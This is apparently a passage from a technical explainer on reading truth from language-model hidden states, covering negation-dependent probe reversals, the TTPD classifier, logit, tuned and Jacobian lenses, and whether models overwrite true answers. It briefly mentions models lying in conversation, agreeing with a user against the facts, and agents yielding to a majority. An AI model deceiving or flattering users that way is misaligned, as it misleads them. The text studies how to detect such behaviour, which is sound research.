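The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and misclassifies both negated ones. The polarity-dependent coordinate is 2 when the names match and −2 when they don't.

The same calculation works for any strengths. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the hidden state is:

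h = τ t_G + τ p t_P

For affirmative statements p is 1, so the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones is 2(t_G + t_P). This is the direction of a mass-mean probe. For negated statements, the same difference is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's average score for true negated statements minus its average score for false ones is therefore:

2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

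If the two directions are orthogonal, |t_G|² is the truth-related variance along t_G, because τ is equally often +1 and −1 and so has a variance of 1. In the same way, |t_P|² is the truth-related variance along t_P. The gap in scores is then proportional to the general direction's share of the variance minus the polarity-dependent direction's share. (If the directions meet at another angle, with cosine c, the difference between the shares shrinks by a factor of 1 − c² but keeps its sign.)

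Poulis and colleagues measured both shares at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining truth-related variance lies along other directions.

| Layer | Share of t_G | Share of t_P | Difference | Predicted ranking of negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.28 | Reversed |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | Chance |
| 16 | Larger than t_P | Declining | Positive | Correct |

The difference is negative in the early layers, passes through zero around layer 12 and is positive from about layer 16. This fits the reversal at layers 4 to 10 and its disappearance in the middle of the network. But the formula predicts only the gap between the average scores, and the AUROC also depends on how widely the scores spread around those averages. In addition, Poulis and colleagues used logistic probes, whose directions can differ from the difference in means.

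Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage of the computation rather than a universal property of how models represent truth.

The crossing doesn't happen at the same depth in every model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, Vicidomini trained a probe on affirmative statements at layer 14, chosen because true and false affirmative statements separated well there. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so the reversal was still almost complete halfway through the network. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, this means the polarity-dependent direction had about 2.4 times as much variance as the general one. The general direction was already present at that layer, where it ranked the negated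 statements with an AUROC of 0.954, but training a probe on affirmative statements alone didn't recover it.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe on LLaMA 30B that scored below chance on negated facts even in the last layers, so the reversal apparently lasted almost to the output. A layer sweep that uses only affirmative statements can't show the reversal or where it ends, because the score on those statements is high both before and after that point.

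The obvious remedy is to train on both polarities, as Bürger and colleagues did with a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe it, the algorithm first uses least squares to find a truth direction from affirmative and negated statements together. It then uses logistic regression to find a polarity direction that separates the two kinds of statement, and feeds a statement's positions along both directions into a final logistic formula. The position along the polarity direction lets the classifier apply a different cut-off to negated statements, though it doesn't indicate truth by itself. *Truth is Universal* reports that TTPD was 94% accurate on simple statements. In scenarios where the model itself produced lies in a conversation, TTPD reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

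Negation may not be the only property that can flip a truth signal. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that the general direction might combine narrower signals, one of which could change sign in French text, for example. The reply was that nobody can test every such change, but that the direction still works on new topics, new types of statement and sentences that end with an exclamation mark.

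### Why a truth direction forms at all

Language models are trained to predict text, without any reward for labelling sentences true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such labels help with prediction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, after a text states that the moon landing was a hoax, another false claim is more likely.

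As evidence, they cite a collection of annotated news articles. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label are "false", and two events from the same article are both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, because annotators label an event "false" when the article presents it as not having happened. An article can report many such events without making any false claims.

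To study the idea in isolation, they generated sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. "Paris, France, Tokyo, Japan" is a true sequence. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct pairs can predict the second attribute better if it represents whether the first was correct. When there are many possible attributes, this lowers the average prediction loss by one bit per sequence when ρ is 0.5 and by about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

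A one-layer transformer can use cancellation to check whether an attribute matches its subject. It could use a vector with one entry for every subject and one for every attribute. When the layer reads "Paris", it subtracts 1 from the "Paris" entry and adds 1 to the entry for "France", the attribute it has memorised for Paris. When it reads "France", it adds 1 to "Paris" and subtracts 1 from "France". The vector is therefore all zeros after "Paris, France", whereas "Paris, Japan" leaves "Paris" and "Japan" at −1 and "France" and "Tokyo" at +1, giving a vector of length 2.

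At this point a linear probe still can't separate the two cases, because the false vectors point in many directions and surround the true ones. Normalization, which rescales each vector to a fixed length, solves this. Suppose every vector also has a constant entry of 1 that depends only on the position in the sequence. The true vector has length 1, so its constant entry stays at 1. The false vector has length √5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks its constant entry to about 0.45. A cut-off between 0.45 and 1 then separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that linear separation in their model requires normalization. The model benefits because the same rescaling makes its prediction of the second attribute more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

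A version with learned embeddings and attention, trained with a ρ of 0.99, memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches. Truth abruptly became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches. It never became readable when all the training sequences were true. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences about real facts went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and think it unlikely that large models use exactly the same one, but they tested two of its predictions in Llama-3-8B. When a sentence followed two false sentences instead of two true ones, its correct last word was about 4.5 times less probable. Adding the difference between the average true and average false hidden states at layer 11, where their classifier was most accurate, tended to make the correct word more probable again.

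The comparison needs the memorised attribute, so a truth direction of this kind can't appear before the model has retrieved the fact. The toy model also contains no negation. It computes whether the subject and the attribute match, and on negated sentences this signal would be reversed, as the early signal in Llama-3.1-8B is. To represent truth, a model must then combine the match with "not", which would explain why the general direction takes over several layers later.

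### When the direction stops changing

Because all layers add to the same residual stream, we can compare a truth direction from one layer with one from another. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The directions (2, 1) and (1, 1), for example, have a cosine of 3/√10 ≈ 0.95. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 means that two directions have something in common.

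Poulis and colleagues compared the probes from every pair of layers. For F0 to F3, the early probes point in different directions and the late ones are much more alike, with a sharp transition in the middle of the network. The probes for the counting tasks (F4 and F5) and the three arithmetic tasks converge more weakly.

For the simple facts, the shares of variance suggest that the balance between the general direction t_G and t_P changes across layers. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P. If the two are orthogonal, this sum is 63° from t_G at layer 7 and 45° from it at layer 12, and it moves closer still as t_P fades. So a probe can read F0 almost perfectly from layer 4, but the direction it reads doesn't settle until the middle layers.

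Cosine similarity is an imperfect test of settling. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their probes are likely to have similar directions for that reason alone. Late probes may resemble each other because the late layers add little at the final token, rather than because the model's representation of truth has settled. Noise lowers the similarity. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 has a less certain direction than one with an AUROC of 1, which could account for some of the weak convergence on the harder tasks.

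Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested settling in another way. They told a model to support or refute a statement, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. In both cases, they took the hidden state from which the model produces its first output token and subtracted the state for the false completion from the state for the true one. They then measured the angle between the two difference vectors. A small angle means that the passage hardly affects the vector's direction.

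In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the vectors are almost perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them starts to fall around layer 9 and reaches its minimum near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, the fall begins around layers 14 to 16 and the minimum comes at layers 20 to 25. The angle never reaches zero, and after the minimum it stays flat for most datasets. It rises again in three of the four models when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and for a set of political fact-checks.

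The timing in Llama-3.1-8B agrees well with the transition that Poulis and colleagues found, but the two experiments measure slightly different things. Swapping a statement's true and false labels would reverse the sign of both its difference vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged, so the angles don't depend on which statements are true. They show when the model's representation of the side it has been told to take becomes stable.

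### Asking the model for a judgement

In the sweeps by Poulis and colleagues described so far, the model read a statement without any instruction. They repeated the experiment with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the hidden state at the final colon. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new truth directions for F0 to F2 were almost perpendicular to the old ones. For the arithmetic and counting tasks, the old and new directions were more alike in the last layers. Differently worded instructions to judge the statement gave very similar directions.

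Probes trained without the instruction often did worse on hidden states from the new prompt. The F0 and F1 probes failed sharply at certain layers, while the arithmetic probes declined less. With the instruction, truth became readable at later layers for some tasks, most clearly F3, and the peak was sometimes lower. But a probe trained on A1 at layer 25 got better at ranking the simple city facts, with its average AUROC rising from 0.96 to 1.0.

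Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to narrow down the cause. Replacing the colon with a period made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't depend on which token comes last. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the directions were close to those without any instruction. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright", the directions moved, though less than with a real question. The probes then carried over between tasks about as well as they had without an instruction.

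The full effect seems to need both a question about correctness and a position just before the answer. At the period of a plain sentence, the model is predicting how the text continues, while after "Answer:" it is predicting a verdict. A probe at that colon may therefore partly detect the answer the model is about to give. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' outputs, so their data can't separate the upcoming answer from a representation of truth. Probe behaviour under instructions to deceive further complicates the interpretation.

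### Layer curves for hallucination

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) also sweeps the layers, using benchmarks for hallucination, which means fluent text that is factually wrong or unsupported. It studied three models with weights quantized to 4 bits each so that they fit on a consumer graphics card. Aiersilan gave the models a right or wrong answer from the benchmark, or a true or false claim, and the probes read the hidden state at the last token of that text. The results therefore concern the truth of supplied text, not the models' own errors.

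The table gives the best AUROC of a linear probe, with the layer in brackets. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers and Qwen has 28.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.914 (13) | 0.904 (16) | 0.915 (19) |
| HaluEval (answers with a source passage) | 0.998 (15) | 0.998 (18) | 0.997 (19) |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.955 (17) | 0.960 (14) | 0.921 (20) |
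| Synthetic facts | 1.00 (32) | 0.998 (18) | 1.00 (17) |

On the first three benchmarks, Llama and Mistral peak between layers 13 and 18, roughly the middle of the network. Qwen peaks about two thirds of the way through. Llama's late peak on the synthetic facts means little, because the AUROC reaches 1.00 at several layers and the choice among them is arbitrary.

These peaks are compatible with a truth signal that is readable from layer 4, because a curve can start rising before the layer where it peaks, and the benchmark statements are harder than "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, the peaks fall at about the depth where the general truth direction overtakes the polarity-dependent one. This may not be a coincidence, because the wrong answers in TruthfulQA imitate popular errors, and a probe that detected only whether words commonly go together would often prefer them.

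The exact positions of the peaks are uncertain. Each dataset has at most 400 items, and a fifth of them are used for testing. With 80 test items, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a difference of a few layers between two peaks could easily be due to chance. Picking the highest point of each curve also inflates the scores slightly. Since all three models were quantized, the results can't show whether quantization moves the peak.

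The near-perfect scores on HaluEval probably reflect an easier task, since the model can compare the answer with a passage instead of remembering the fact. Aiersilan also measured how widely the last token spreads its attention over the text. In the first layer, this measure alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. Such a strong signal in the first layer suggests that much of the comparison is superficial.

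Other small models also peak near the middle. Vicidomini swept the layers of 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using facts that many of them only partly knew. The best layer ranged from 36% of the depth in Llama-3.2-3B to 63% in a Granite model, so always using the middle layer would be roughly right but often several layers off. The largest model in any of these sweeps has 9 billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models or for models trained to reason at length.

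### Beyond the last token

All these curves come from a single token position. A sweep across layers at the final period can show when information about truth arrives there, but the model may have computed it in an earlier layer at another position, such as the country name, and then moved it to the period. In that case, the layer where the curve rises reflects when the information moved.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces a probe's score back to the input tokens. It splits every hidden state into parts, one for each input token, and passes the parts through the network separately. To make the parts add up to the original hidden state, it holds the attention weights and feed-forward activations at their values from the normal run. A linear probe's score is then a sum of contributions from individual tokens. Each feed-forward neuron responds to all the parts at once, so the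 split depends on a choice about how much of the neuron's output to credit to each part.

The test put misinformation in front of a question and masked the words that contributed most to an "untruthful" score. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of facts, accuracy was 61% with no added information, 3% with the misinformation and 59% after masking. An earlier method, which masks words whose own hidden states a probe classifies as untruthful, reached 16%. However, the earlier method did better with two Qwen models on TruthfulQA.

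The recovery shows that the probe's score can help locate words that mislead the model. It doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction, because masking removes the words themselves and everything the model computes from them. The layer sweeps don't show this either, because they don't change any hidden states. A curve could be nearly perfect from layer 4 even if the model never used the signal at that layer to answer.

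## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens show at each layer?

A lens applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from a middle layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token. Repeating this at each layer shows how the model's prediction forms. Unlike the probes in a layer sweep, a lens needs no labelled statements.

### The logit lens

A writer who publishes under the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It skips every layer after layer l and goes straight to the output step:

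p_l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, norm is the model's final normalization, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) extends the logit lens from older models to Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

Belrose and colleagues derive the lens from the full computation. The final hidden state is h_l plus the outputs F of all the later layers, so the model's actual output is:

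p = softmax(W_U norm(h_l + F_(l+1) + ... + F_L))

The logit lens sets the outputs of all later layers to zero. After the last layer there are no such outputs, so the lens gives exactly the same prediction as the model.

In GPT-2, the first model nostalgebraist tried, the logit lens's probabilities move fairly steadily towards the final ones. But as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, the method assumes that a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. This assumption can fail because only the last layers have to match W_U, and an earlier layer can store "France" along any direction that later layers can use.

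### Failures and bias

In some models, the assumption fails for most of the network. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token itself. For the Paris sentence, this would mean predicting "in" at the position of "in". Keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the ones before it helped GPT-Neo somewhat, but not enough.

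A lens can also give sensible-looking predictions and still be biased towards certain tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer. For an unbiased lens, the two averages would be equal for every token. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where p(v) is the final layer's average for token v and q(v) is the lens's:

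D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the model gives "Rome" an average probability of 4% while the lens gives it 64%. The divergence is 0.04 × log₂(0.04/0.64) + 0.96 × log₂(0.96/0.36) ≈ 1.2 bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia-12B by only 0.0068 bits.

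This bias makes it risky to interpret changes in the lens readings across layers as changes in the model's prediction. If a lens gives "Paris" too low a probability at layer 12 on every prompt, that probability will rise after layer 12 whether or not the later layers add any information about the question. Belrose and colleagues compare this to a forecaster whose probabilities always drift in a known direction, and who would lose money to anyone who bet on the drift.

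### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues make two corrections. First, the later layers' outputs don't average to zero, so leaving them out can give the output step a vector unlike any it normally receives. They add a learned constant vector, b_l, to make up for the missing outputs. Second, hidden states vary along different directions at different depths. In Pythia-12B, for instance, layer 4 introduces two entries that vary so much that they dominate the rest, and the other entries drift gradually from layer to layer. A learned matrix, A_l, translates the directions of layer l into those of the final layer. The result is the tuned lens:

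q_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The tuned lens gives each layer its own affine map, which consists of a matrix A_l and an offset b_l. Before training, A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training keeps the language model fixed and adjusts the map to minimise the KL divergence D(p‖q_l) between the model's final prediction p and the lens's prediction q_l, averaged over many positions in ordinary text. Training the maps for every layer of a model took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

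To see what the correction can do, take the prompt "The capital of France is" and suppose that only two tokens matter. A middle hidden state gives "Paris" a score of 0.5 and "Rome" a score of 2. The logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of:

e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^2) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 7.39) ≈ 18%

Now suppose the tuned lens has learned an offset that lowers the score of "Rome" by 2. (The real offset enters before normalization, but here we can apply its effect directly to the score.) The scores become 0.5 and 0, and "Paris" gets:

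e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 1) ≈ 62%

The offset is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information specific to France. On a prompt about Italy where the scores are 0.5 for "Paris" and 4 for "Rome", the corrected lens still gives "Rome" a probability of 82%.

With the logit lens, the model appears to pick Rome first and correct itself later, but the same hidden state already favours Paris when read with the tuned lens. The choice of lens therefore matters a great deal for claims that a model finds the right answer and then loses it, such as those in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which uses the logit lens to study how models count characters.

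### Tests of the tuned lens

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the actual next token. The improvement held for BLOOM-560M, where the logit lens had failed, and at every depth in the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

A tuned lens trained on one model can work on a fine-tuned version of it. Belrose and colleagues trained a tuned lens on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from LLaMA-13B. On general text, this lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On chat data, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

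A lens can predict well while relying on different information than the model does. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output the most. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

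In a further test on Pythia-160M, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the ten most influential directions with values from other text, then checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's output shifted in the same way. The shifts were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These experiments used general text, so they support using the lens to predict the next token but don't test its predictions on true and false statements.

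Belrose and colleagues also used the lenses to measure a question's prediction depth, the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. For eleven tasks, they compared this depth in Pythia-12B with how late in training the model's answer to each question stopped changing. Questions that the model learned later also tended to take more layers to answer. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, between 0.16 and 0.66. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on eight of them, including two where it was negative.

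### From the next token to a truth reading

A lens reads a next-token prediction, so like the model's final output, it gives no verdict on a plain statement unless the prompt asks for one. With "This statement is:" added, an experimenter can compare the scores of "TRUE" and "FALSE" at the colon. At layer l, the logit lens gives the difference:

s_l = (u_TRUE − u_FALSE) · norm(h_l)

The vectors u_TRUE and u_FALSE are the rows of W_U for the two tokens. A positive s_l favours "TRUE". For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter compares the answer options instead. Belrose and colleagues, for example, recorded the log probability of each option at every layer.

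Apart from the normalization, the difference between the TRUE and FALSE logits under either lens is a linear probe, like a truth probe. A truth probe learns its direction from labelled statements, while the logit lens uses u_TRUE − u_FALSE at every layer. The tuned lens uses A_lᵀ(u_TRUE − u_FALSE), which can change from layer to layer but is learned from the model's output. A truth probe can succeed at a layer where both lenses are at chance, because the model may represent truth along a direction that neither lens uses.

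The added prompt also changes what the experimenter is measuring. The statement's hidden states stay the same because the prompt comes after them, but the lens now reads the colon, where the model is preparing a verdict. A truth probe at the period and a lens at the colon may become accurate at different layers simply because information takes additional layers to move from the period to the colon.

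A question placed before the statement changes the statement's hidden states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* demonstrates this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a newer lens, the Jacobian lens. The model read the same passage after being asked for either the next word or that word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, it gave an adjective, but words such as "adjective" appeared among the lens's top readings of the passage only when it was asked for the part of speech. A lens may therefore fail to show a verdict on a statement because the prompt didn't ask for one, even if the model has the information.

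The result also depends on which tokens are tracked. "TRUE", "True" and "true" are usually different tokens, and a model may favour one that the experimenter isn't tracking. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses lenses to study AI agents that give in to a majority, tracks the first token of each important word in a possible answer and discards any token shared by two possible answers.

Bias towards one of the answer tokens can also lower a lens's accuracy. Suppose s_l is 3 for "The city of Paris is in France" and 1 for "The city of Chicago is in Canada". Both readings favour "TRUE", so the accuracy is 50%, but the true statement has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2, which is equivalent to subtracting 2 from every score, raises the accuracy to 100%. An offset like this can therefore make a lens look much more accurate without improving how well it separates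 true statements from false ones.

Even with the right tokens and cut-off, the readings converge on the model's final answer. If the model gives a wrong verdict because it lacks the fact or is agreeing with the user, the lens will show that same verdict at the last layer.

### What a tuned lens can hide

Training a lens to predict the output pushes the lens to ignore anything that doesn't affect the output, which is a problem if you're looking for a truth signal that the model has but doesn't express. The two toy models used earlier to compare decoding with use illustrate this. In both, the middle layer holds the truth of the statement in t (+1 or −1), while the output depends only on v, which is still 0. The last layer adds t to v in model A, but always adds 1 in model B.

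Suppose we train a tuned lens for the middle layer of each model on equal numbers of true and false statements, leaving out normalization. The table shows the readings for a false statement.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, middle layer | False | False |
| Logit lens, middle layer | 50% "TRUE" | 50% "TRUE" |
| Tuned lens, middle layer | 12% "TRUE" | 88% "TRUE" |
| Final output | 12% "TRUE" | 88% "TRUE" |

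In model B, the best possible tuned lens gives t a weight of zero, because t has no effect on the final prediction. It favours "TRUE" for every statement, although a truth probe could separate true from false perfectly at the same layer.

The tuned lens can also mislead in model A. It reads the correct verdict from the middle layer before the model has written anything to v, because the matrix A_l has learned to perform the last layer's computation. This reading could suggest that the model has already computed its verdict, when the hidden state only contains the information needed to compute it.

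*Verbalizable Representations* reports similar behaviour in real models. When a prompt requires intermediate steps that the model doesn't write down, the tuned lens tends to show the final output instead of those steps. The paper concludes that the tuned lens is less useful than the simpler logit lens for inspecting internal computation.

Belrose and colleagues had a good reason for their choice of training target, though, because a lens trained on correct answers could learn to work out things that the model never does. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives the same warning about its own tuned lenses, which are trained on the true next-token probabilities of artificial sequences. The paper accepts the risk because its aim is only to test whether the hidden states contain the information. A truth probe has the same purpose and carries the same risk.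 The original tuned lens is better suited to finding how early the model's eventual answer becomes predictable, which is a different question from whether a layer contains the truth.

### How much of the hidden state survives

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information the tuned lens loses. They showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether each picture contained a certain object. They then trained probes to recover details of the picture from the hidden states, from tuned-lens scores at every layer, and from the final scores.

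The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects. The first two columns show accuracy on the object in the question, and the last shows the average error in the number of other objects.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens at every layer, all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
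| Tuned lens at every layer, top two tokens | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| Final scores, top two tokens | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.33 | 2.00 |

In practice, the top two tokens are "yes" and "no". Their final scores contain almost no information about the object's colour, but their tuned-lens scores across the layers still predict it correctly 62% of the time. The lens therefore keeps some information that the answer leaves out. Much of the lost accuracy comes from tracking only two tokens, since adding other spellings of "yes" and "no" brings the accuracy close to that of the hidden state.

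The final layer also contains more information than the answer does. When given as many final scores as there were numbers in the two-token trajectory, the probe identified the colour with an accuracy of 0.85. The trajectory still gave a better prediction of the number of other objects, with an error of 1.13 against 1.27 for the final scores.

These results concern colours and shapes, so they offer only indirect evidence about truth. The colour and shape belong to the object the model was asked about, which may be why they survive better than the count of other objects. A truth signal that the model doesn't need for its answer, like t in model B, might survive less well, as the count did. Recovering the colour also took a probe trained on the pattern of "yes" and "no" scores. The usual way of reading the lens would show only how likely the model was to answer "yes".

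*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lens readings can predict if a model's answer is correct. Six models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and random forest classifiers predicted which answers were right. The lens classifiers used readings from every layer, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how spread out they are) and the rank of the token the model produced. The hidden-state classifiers used only the hidden state at the first token of the answer, taken from the best single layer.

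The table gives the AUROC for the three models that had a tuned lens available. For the last column, each model answered and then rated its own confidence.

| Model and questions | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Hidden state | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.647 | 0.783 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.631 | 0.512 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.829 | 0.647 | 0.537 |
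| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 0.798 | 0.770 | 0.740 | 0.590 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.684 | 0.501 |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The tuned lens matches the model's output better than the logit lens does, but it was never better at detecting wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the differences between the two are small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that shifting and scaling the hidden states adds no predictive information.

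The gap between the lenses and the hidden states is harder to interpret because the lens classifiers used every layer, while the hidden-state classifiers used only one. A random forest also splits the data on one number at a time, which suits a few informative measures, such as entropy, better than thousands of entries that each contain a little of the signal. A linear probe might have done better on the same hidden states. The gap also depends on the metric. On TriviaQA, the hidden-state classifiers had higher accuracy than the logit-lens ones for three of the six models, although their AUROC was lower for all six.

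When Liu and colleagues trained separate lens classifiers for each layer, the early layers did about as well as the late ones. In every model, classifiers that used all layers except the last had a higher AUROC than those that used only the last. But when classifiers could use every layer, the most important features were the entropy and the probability of the chosen token at the last layer. Both mainly reflect how confident the model is, so the classifiers could easily miss a misconception that the model repeats with confidence.

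### Newer lenses

Full tuned lenses are expensive for large models, because each A_l has as many entries as the square of the hidden state's length. With 4,096 entries in the hidden state, this is about 16.8 million numbers per layer. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, replace the matrix with the identity plus a product of two narrow matrices:

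A_l = I + (α/r) B_l C_l

Here B_l has r columns, C_l has r rows, and α is a fixed scale. With r = 64, the lens needs about 0.5 million numbers per layer. This let them train 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, covering the outputs of attention and feed-forward steps as well as the residual stream. Earlier lenses for the residual stream had been trained only on models of up to about 20 billion parameters, except for a few low-rank versions trained on somewhat larger models.

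The saving reduces accuracy somewhat. In GPT-2 Small, the narrow lens's top token matched that of a full tuned lens 89% of the time at the final layer, but only 57% at the first. The full lens was also furthest from the model's output in the early layers, so early readings are the least reliable with either version.

The Jacobian lens, the one used in the part-of-speech experiment, avoids training on the model's predictions altogether. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the hidden state would change the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. Averaging these effects over positions and many texts gives a matrix J_l, and the lens is:

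softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

In the toy models, the Jacobian lens gives the false statement a 12% chance of "TRUE" in model A, because a change in t changes the final v. In model B, t has no effect on v, so the lens gives a tie, which shows neither the model's constant preference for "TRUE" nor the truth signal.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the readings as content that the model could put into words later. They needn't be predictions of the next token. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while copying an unrelated sentence. At one position in the copied sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in later layers. In the last few layers, it showed the next piece of the sentence.

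The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and it can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant, the R-lens, that gives less noisy readings in early layers. The original version may not suit every model. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens recovered none of 11 test items at any setting tried. Even at the best setting, it ranked the right token about 100 times lower than the logit lens did.

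Like a truth probe, a lens cannot show whether later layers use the information it reads. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) therefore combines logit-lens readings with interventions on the hidden states. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the parts of a model where a behaviour is easiest to see are not always the parts where an intervention changes it most.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that turns a hidden state into a passage of text rather than single tokens. Two copies of the language model are trained together. One writes a description of the hidden state, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so unlike a tuned lens's training, it does not directly favor discarding information that the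 output leaves out. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states, so a weak truth signal could still be lost. The descriptions usually get the general theme right, but they also contain false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. Because a language model writes the descriptions, a description that calls a statement false could reflect that model's own knowledge rather than anything in the hidden state.

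## Does a model reach the true answer in its middle layers and then lose it?

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", but the logit lens puts "Canberra" ahead at layer 16. It is tempting to conclude that the model had found the right answer and that later layers replaced it. We can call this overwriting. To test for it, we need a list of candidate answers and a score s_l(c) for each candidate c at each layer l, usually from a lens. Overwriting has occurred if the true answer leads at a middle layer m and a false one leads at the last layer L:

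s_m(true) > s_m(c) for every false c

s_L(true) < s_L(c) for at least one false c

This definition is about the model's prediction, which can change while the information stays in the hidden state. In the toy models from earlier, the hidden state holds the truth in t, and the output uses only v. Let a positive v favour the true answer. A wrong answer can then come about in several ways:

| What happened | v at the middle layer | v at the last layer | t at the last layer |
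|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting, truth signal erased | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Overwriting, truth signal intact | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| True answer never led, truth signal intact | 0 | −1 | +1 |

A lens reads v and a truth probe reads t, so neither method can tell all three cases apart alone.

### False examples in the prompt

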